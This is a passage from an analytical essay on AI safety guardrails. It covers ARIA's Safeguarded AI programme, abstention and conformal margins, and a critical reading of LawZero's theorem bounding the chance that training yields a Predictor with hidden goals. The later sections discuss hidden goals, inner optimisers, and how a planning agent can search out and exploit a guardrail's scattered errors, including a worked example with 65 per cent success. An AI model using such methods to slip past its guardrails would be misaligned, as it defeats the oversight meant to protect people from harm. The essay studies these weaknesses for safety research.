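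In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, Dalrymple's successor Ammann adds that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. She still wants a modelling language that can express both probabilities and Knightian uncertainty, and she lists water and wastewater operations among the systems it should eventually describe. According to ARIA's *Funded projects* page, the theory teams are aiming for models that "soundly over approximate" many domains, meaning that they allow for at least everything that can really happen.

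By late 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page carried a funding call for software components with machine-checked proofs under clearly stated assumptions. A separate team would then attack the components. Software is a sensible place to start because the rules of a programming language already define what a program does and don't have to be learned from data. But starting there postpones the question about learned intervals. In the thesis, Ammann acknowledges that as proofs become easier to produce, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, and relies on people to audit these and on run-time checks that compare observations with the model. Storyboard18's *World running out of time for AI safety* (2026) reports that Dalrymple himself doubts whether full guarantees of reliability will arrive in time and recommends work on controlling and reducing the harm.

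### Refusing to answer

A guardrail can also abstain and leave the decision to a person when it cannot assess an action. *KMM-CP* (2026) applies this approach to conformal prediction by limiting the guarantee to cases that resemble the calibration data closely enough for reweighting to be reliable.

Abstention works only if the system can detect that a case is unfamiliar. It therefore helps when the networks in an ensemble disagree, but not when they are all confidently wrong. Abstention also selects which cases the system answers, so the error rate on those cases can differ from the overall rate. *Online selective conformal inference* (2025) gives an example in which a standard method had an acceptable error rate overall, but a much higher one among the cases where it gave a single answer. Recalibrating on those cases brought their error rate close to the target.

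Waiting for a review must also be safe. A water company can usually keep its current settings while an engineer looks at a proposal, but during a fire or a contamination alarm the delay may cause harm. If the guardrail refers too many safe actions, reviewers may start approving referrals without checking them.

Operators can combine corrections, but each one they add rejects more safe actions. Three independent checks that individually reject 3, 5 and 10 per cent of safe actions together reject about 17 per cent. For irreversible actions, it makes sense to start with physical limits that do not depend on the learned model, then use an ensemble to catch errors in detail, and finally test the whole system on the actions the planner selects. The percentages in the table come from the example with a threshold of 0.1 per cent.

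| Correction | What it assumes | Missing mode | Error in detail | Error selected by search | Safe actions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed margin or wider plausible set | A known limit on the understatement factor | No, since the factor is too large | Yes, if the factor is small | Only if the margin covers the most extreme error | 2% for a factor of 1.33, 82% for 25, nearly all for 20,000 |
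| Highest estimate in an ensemble | The networks make different mistakes | Only if some networks keep the mode | Partly | Partly, and less as errors become correlated | 3 to 5% with five networks |
| Penalty for disagreement | The penalty outweighs any false payoff | Only if the networks disagree | Partly | Partly | None outright, but the planner avoids uncertain actions |
| Conformal margin from random cases | New cases are exchangeable with old ones | No | On average | No | Depends on typical errors and the chosen coverage |
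| Conformal margin from the planner's choices | The same planner and kind of task, with outcomes that someone can check | Only if the checks reveal it | On average | Yes, on average | Depends on the target failure rate |
| Worst case over intervals or sets | Every set contains the truth | Only if the set allows for it | Yes | Yes | Many if the sets are wide or the horizon is long |
| Audited or physics-based model | The auditors know the relevant mechanisms | Only if an auditor thinks of it or a physical limit covers it | Yes, within the audited range | Yes, within the audited range | Every action outside that range |
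| Abstention | The system recognises unfamiliar cases, and waiting is safe | Only if it causes visible uncertainty | Partly | Partly | Every safe action that looks unfamiliar, unless a person approves it |

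## Judging the argument that training will not produce dangerous errors

The corrections described so far are meant to catch dangerous errors, on the assumption that they will occur. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* argues instead that a suitable training process is very unlikely to produce errors that combine to cause a catastrophe. The paper comes from LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director. LawZero's announcement of the paper, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), calls the argument a formal safety case.

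The argument covers only the danger that training gives one component, a network called the Predictor, hidden goals. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe the underlying idea in *The Scientist AI*. They say agency rests on affordances (the means to act), goal-directedness and intelligence, and they want to limit the first two while pursuing the third.

### Recording who said what

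Language models learn by imitating text that people wrote, so they may pick up human goals along with human knowledge. The Predictor would learn from similar text, but with most sentences converted into "communication acts", which record that a particular source said something at a particular time. Only direct measurements, the outputs of executed programs and proven statements would count as facts. If a claim that the Earth is flat appears on a website, the training data would record only that it appeared there.

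Whenever a source makes a claim, the Predictor must also estimate the probability that the claim is true. A second network, the Explainer, generates other unobserved statements that might account for the record. For example, if an engineer writes in a maintenance log that a valve was closed, the Predictor estimates the probability that it was closed, and perhaps the probability that the engineer filled in the log from memory. An operator can then ask whether the valve was closed, rather than what an engineer would write about it.

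This works only if the network can apply the distinction to subjects where it has seen hardly any facts. When Rob Wiblin asked about this on the 80,000 Hours podcast in April 2026, before the paper appeared, Bengio replied that if the network failed to generalise, its probabilities would stay far from 0 and 1. A guardrail would then be overcautious, which is the safer way to fail. But networks can also be confidently wrong about unfamiliar cases, as in the earlier example of burst mains in summer. The paper treats the transfer to new subjects as an assumption to test. It also gives requirements for the process that converts raw text into records, but no finished algorithm.

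### Training that ignores consequences

Training minimises an objective $J$, which is zero only when all the Predictor's answers match the exact posterior. The exact posterior depends only on the prior and the data, so what people do with the answers does not affect it. A partly trained network might still come to favour some answers because of what people do with them, so the paper adds a rule, called consequence-invariance, that nothing in the training process may reward, penalise or select a Predictor because of what its deployed answers cause.

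Developers are allowed to train the Predictor to forecast that announcing a water shortage will make people fill their bathtubs, but not to keep a version because its announcements reduced consumption. They are also not allowed to keep a version because its forecasts were more accurate after deployment, since a forecaster can become more accurate by making its forecasts come true.

Critics of the 2025 proposal objected that a predictor that ignores the effects of its own answers describes a slightly different world from the real one. The 2026 design addresses this by treating each published answer as an intervention. The Predictor can estimate what would happen if an answer were published, but the training signal does not depend on what happens after publication.

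The formal version of the rule is a symmetry condition. When two futures share the same past and are equally likely under the prior, swapping them turns a Predictor into a counterpart, and training must treat the two Predictors alike. In one of the paper's examples, a point moves randomly left or right along a line, and the published forecast influences its direction. A Predictor that respects the mirror symmetry cannot steer the point towards +5 from both sides, because it would also have to steer it towards −5. It can still steer the point towards 0, because swapping left and right leaves 0 in place.

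Protection against a particular harm therefore depends on whether that harm has equally probable counterparts. A burst main in the east of a city might have a counterpart in the west, but the loss of the whole water supply has no obvious counterpart. Bengio and colleagues call this a critical caveat but do not analyse it. They also say that the formal rule is difficult to test from a network's behaviour. People can also break the rule outside the training code. If a company releases five versions and keeps the one its customers like best, it has selected for consequences even if every training run obeyed the rule.

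### What counts as a dangerous Predictor

The guardrail also uses the Predictor. Before the system releases an answer, the Predictor estimates the probability of a specified harm $H$ both if the system releases the answer and if it withholds it. If releasing the answer would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a threshold $\alpha$ (not the $\alpha$ of Proposition 4.5), the system withholds it. This assumes that withholding an answer is safe.

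A Predictor is dangerous if deploying it behind its own guardrail raises the log-odds of harm by more than a limit $A_{\text{safe}}$, compared with never answering. For example, if $A_{\text{safe}}$ is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, a dangerous Predictor more than doubles the odds of harm. If the probability of harm without any answers were one in a million, a dangerous Predictor would raise it above about two in a million.

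The treatment of small probabilities matters when judging a claim of this kind. To avoid infinite log-odds, the paper replaces every probability below some small $\varepsilon$ with $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ were one in a thousand, a Predictor that raised the probability of harm from one in a billion to one in a thousand would count as having no effect.

The probabilities in this definition come from the exact posterior, not from the real world. If nobody has recorded the bypass pipe, the exact posterior may give it a negligible probability. A Predictor would then count as safe even if it approved the change that bursts the main.

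The paper also assumes that the exact posterior would stay within $A_{\text{safe}}$ throughout a deployment. The guardrail does not ensure this, because the small increases it permits can accumulate. Suppose each of 1,000 answers raises the odds of harm by 1 per cent, just below a threshold of $\alpha = 0.01$. If the effects multiply, the odds rise about 21,000-fold.

### The theorem

Training starts from a random network and involves further random choices, so the same process can produce many different Predictors. Theorem 5.26 bounds the probability that it produces a dangerous one. It sorts the possible Predictors into narrow bands according to their loss $J$ and uses two quantities:

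- **$R_{\text{shell}}$** is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band among randomly initialised networks, before training.
- **$C_{\text{bad}}$** is a limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous fraction within a band.

At every training step,

$$P(\text{dangerous Predictor}) \;\le\; C_{\text{bad}}\, R_{\text{shell}}$$

By definition, the dangerous fraction in each band is at most $R_{\text{shell}}$ before training and at most $C_{\text{bad}} R_{\text{shell}}$ afterwards. The overall probability after training is a weighted average of the fractions in the bands, so it is also at most $C_{\text{bad}} R_{\text{shell}}$, which proves the bound.

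The invented numbers in this table show how much the bound can vary.

| Invented case | $R_{\text{shell}}$ | $C_{\text{bad}}$ | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous Predictors are rare, and training hardly favours them | $10^{-12}$ | 100 | One in ten billion |
| They are equally rare, but training strongly favours them | $10^{-12}$ | $10^{12}$ | 1, which says nothing |
| They are fairly common | 0.02 | 100 | 2, which says nothing |

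The theorem requires only that $C_{\text{bad}}$ be finite, which is a very weak condition. If there are finitely many bands and the smallest nonzero dangerous fraction is one in a trillion, then a $C_{\text{bad}}$ of a trillion always satisfies the condition, because no fraction can exceed 1. The bound is useful only if $C_{\text{bad}}$ is much smaller than $1/R_{\text{shell}}$. Bengio and colleagues argue that this is plausible but do not prove it.

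*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critique of the 2024 harm bounds, asks whether anyone can enforce the condition behind such a guarantee without assuming what the guarantee was supposed to establish. The same question applies here, because someone who already knew that dangerous Predictors were rare and that training did not favour them would hardly need the theorem. The theorem is useful because it separates these two claims, which researchers can investigate independently.

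The paper offers a simpler result for readers who doubt the condition on $C_{\text{bad}}$. With unlimited computation, the Predictor approaches the exact posterior and becomes as safe as that posterior. But this result does not quantify the safety of a network trained for a finite time.

### Why dangerous Predictors might be rare

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the rarity argument with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Severe harm to 100 healthy users might require the guardrail to misjudge 100 replies to each. If 1 per cent of the Predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all 10,000 is $0.01^{10{,}000} = 10^{-20{,}000}$. They stress that the 1 per cent is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence.

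An appendix replaces independence with geometry. It treats a Predictor's errors as a direction in a space with $d$ dimensions, roughly one for each possible query. Suppose $m$ of these dimensions matter for the harm, and the Predictor is dangerous only if at least a share $v$ of its squared error falls on them. If all directions are equally likely, the average share is $m/d$. For $v > m/d$, the dangerous fraction is at most

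$$\exp\!\left[-\frac{d}{2}\left(v\ln\frac{v}{m/d} + (1-v)\ln\frac{1-v}{1-m/d}\right)\right]$$

With 10,000 dimensions, 100 of them relevant to harm, and a required share of 10 per cent, the bound is about $10^{-314}$. But if errors fall disproportionately in the harmful dimensions, so that a typical share is already 10 per cent, the exponent is zero and the bound is 1. The appendix acknowledges that this can happen when harmful errors lie along "flat" directions, changes to the network that barely affect its loss.

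A missing mode can be an error of this kind. In the earlier example, losing the true theory C reduced the average predicted harm from 0.0197 to 0.0017. The KL divergence from the exact answer is about 0.03 nats. If questions about this hazard make up one in 10,000 training queries, the error raises the average loss by only 0.000003 nats, so losing the theory might leave the network in the same loss band. The paper requires training to give safety questions a minimum total weight, but this helps only if enough of that weight goes to questions about this hazard.

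A missing mode also produces coordinated errors without any plan. For example, losing theory C, about the bypass pipe, made the network misjudge 20 changes at once. If one in 1,000 networks in a band has lost C, and that loss is enough to make each of them dangerous, then $R_{\text{shell}}$ is at least one in 1,000, however many separate misjudgements the harm requires.

The paper excludes harm from "honest but uncoordinated mistakes" caused by too little data or computation. But its formal definition of a dangerous Predictor does not refer to honesty or goals, so a network that lost C by accident can still meet it. The theorem remains true in that case, but the argument that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is tiny no longer applies.

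### Confident errors that become rare

The paper argues separately that the Predictor will be accurate. According to Proposition 4.14, enough computation makes confident errors (the failures at level $\rho$ described earlier) rare among the queries that arise in deployment.

In any such failure, the learned and exact probabilities differ by more than $\rho/2$. The proposition follows immediately from Assumption 4.13, under which differences above any fixed size become rare as training continues. The proposition therefore adds little to the assumption, which gives no rate. A guardrail with a threshold of one in a million would need a similarly small $\rho$, and the proposition does not indicate how long training would take to make differences of that size rare.

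Rare errors can still matter if a planner searches for them. Suppose continued training reduces the share of ordinary queries with confident errors from one in a thousand to one in a million, and then to one in a billion. A planner that tries a million random queries is practically certain to find an error at the first rate, but has a 63 per cent chance at the second and a 0.1 per cent chance at the third. Continued training therefore greatly reduces the risk from random search.

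A planner that can trace the model's errors towards their source needs far fewer attempts to find one. In the extreme case, it finds an error whenever one exists. The Predictor then gives a wrong answer to every query the planner selects, at every stage of training, even though its error rate on ordinary queries approaches zero. The proposition assumes a fixed distribution of queries, so it does not cover this planner, which changes its queries whenever the Predictor changes. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a Predictor with finite training may remain overconfident on some rare queries, and they suggest extra caution in safety-critical uses.

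### Coordination from an outside planner

The chatbot calculation treats the harmful replies as fixed, so the guardrail has to misjudge every one of them. A planner can choose its replies instead. Suppose that at each of the 10,000 turns, the planner has 1,000 possible replies that would advance the harm, and the guardrail independently misjudges each with probability 1 per cent. The chance that it judges all 1,000 correctly is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.00004. The planner can therefore find a misjudged reply at every one of the 10,000 turns with probability

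$$\left(1-0.99^{1000}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.65$$

At the same error rate, the probability of success has risen from $10^{-20{,}000}$ to 65 per cent. The Predictor in this example has no hidden goal and makes only scattered errors, while the planner supplies the goal and the coordination.

The paper excludes adversarial queries and the safety of agents built on the Predictor. These exclusions matter because Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the Predictor's first planned use is as a guardrail for existing AI agents that nobody fully trusts. Such an agent brings back the affordances and goals that Fornasiere and colleagues want to limit.

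Bengio acknowledged the problem in the interview, calling the completely adversarial case "hopeless" because no guardrail is perfect. He proposes training the agent and the guardrail together as one network. Developers would stop the agent from optimising in areas where the guardrail is uncertain. The network would also estimate how reliable its answers are, so that the system could reject questions it would answer unreliably.

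Joint training, like other forms of abstention, could work well for errors where the network's uncertainty is high, but not for a theory that the network no longer represents. It is also impossible when another company has already trained the agent. Bengio called the jointly trained agent the most ambitious part of the programme and said it might take years rather than months.

### Hidden goals and limited computation

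Another objection concerns inner optimisers, which are networks that have learned to pursue a goal that their training never rewarded. Bengio and colleagues reply that the cause of the errors does not matter. An inner optimiser would need many coordinated errors to bring about a difficult harm, and training does not reward them. Its goal would also either appear in the Explainer's statements, where people could audit it, or produce errors that raise the loss. The Predictor keeps no memory between queries, which makes long plans harder to carry out.

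Even if inner optimisers are rare among random networks, training could still find them. Almost no random network can translate French, yet training reliably finds networks that can. The loss bands are meant to deal with this. Translating French lowers the loss on French text, so the ability should be common among random networks with a very low loss on such text. According to the paper, a hidden goal does not lower the loss in this way. But if pursuing goals internally were an efficient way to predict well, dangerous networks could be common in the low-loss bands, and $R_{\text{shell}}$ would be large. If gradient descent reached dangerous networks more easily than harmless ones with the same loss, $C_{\text{bad}}$ would be large.

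The paper concedes that a network might hold beliefs it cannot express in words. It therefore claims only a partial solution to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to make a network report what it internally represents as true.

Bengio and colleagues address the objection that nobody can compute the exact posterior. They reply that approximation errors require wider margins and more abstention, but do not create a reward for steering the world. This is a good answer to the worry about hidden goals, but it does not resolve the exploitation challenge, because a planner can exploit an error whatever its origin. Setting a margin also requires an estimate of the approximation error, which the paper leaves to future work.

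*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, which discusses the earlier proposal, argues that the system would have the same alignment failures as agentic AI and that the method would fall short in both theory and practice. The first objection is stronger against a complete system than against the Predictor alone. Bengio explained in the interview that anyone with a good predictor can turn it into an agent by asking which action is most likely to achieve a goal.

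Wiblin also suggested that an agent could outwit a guardrail trained with much less data and computation. Bengio agreed, though he expects a guardrail to need less computation than an agent because it specialises in predicting harm. Other critics think frontier AI is advancing so quickly that the whole approach may arrive too late.

### Measuring the two factors

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* does not measure $C_{\text{bad}}$ or $R_{\text{shell}}$ and says that neither can be computed directly in practice. It proposes a way to test the claim that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small. Researchers would train networks from many random starting points, group them by loss, and search for dangerous ones in the bands where training concentrates. Finding many would show that the claim is false, but finding none would not prove it.

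$R_{\text{shell}}$ would be very hard to estimate directly. Trained networks end up in low-loss bands, where random networks almost never fall, so researchers would first have to find enough untrained networks with a low loss. To show that fewer than one in a million of these are dangerous, they would again need about three million harmless ones. Bengio and colleagues suggest that sampling methods from statistical physics could help find such rare networks.

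For $C_{\text{bad}}$, they suggest checking whether features that influence training, such as the size of the gradients, predict which networks in a band are dangerous. If these features do, training could favour dangerous networks by accident. A problem as small as the exploding bandit would be a sensible place to start, because its exact posterior is known and small networks take little compute to train.

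In one experiment that Bengio described to 80,000 Hours, researchers would train models with fewer than 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare their honesty and capability with those of ordinary models of the same size. In another, they would fine-tune larger existing models, although Bengio said that this loses the mathematical guarantee, which requires training from scratch. Tests of deception could show whether the new training makes models more honest, but they would not measure either factor in the theorem.

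Bengio said in the same interview that safety from deceptive behaviour needs to be on the scale of 99.999 per cent as AI approaches superintelligence. For the theorem to guarantee that level, $C_{\text{bad}} R_{\text{shell}}$ would have to be at most one in 100,000 for every relevant harm.
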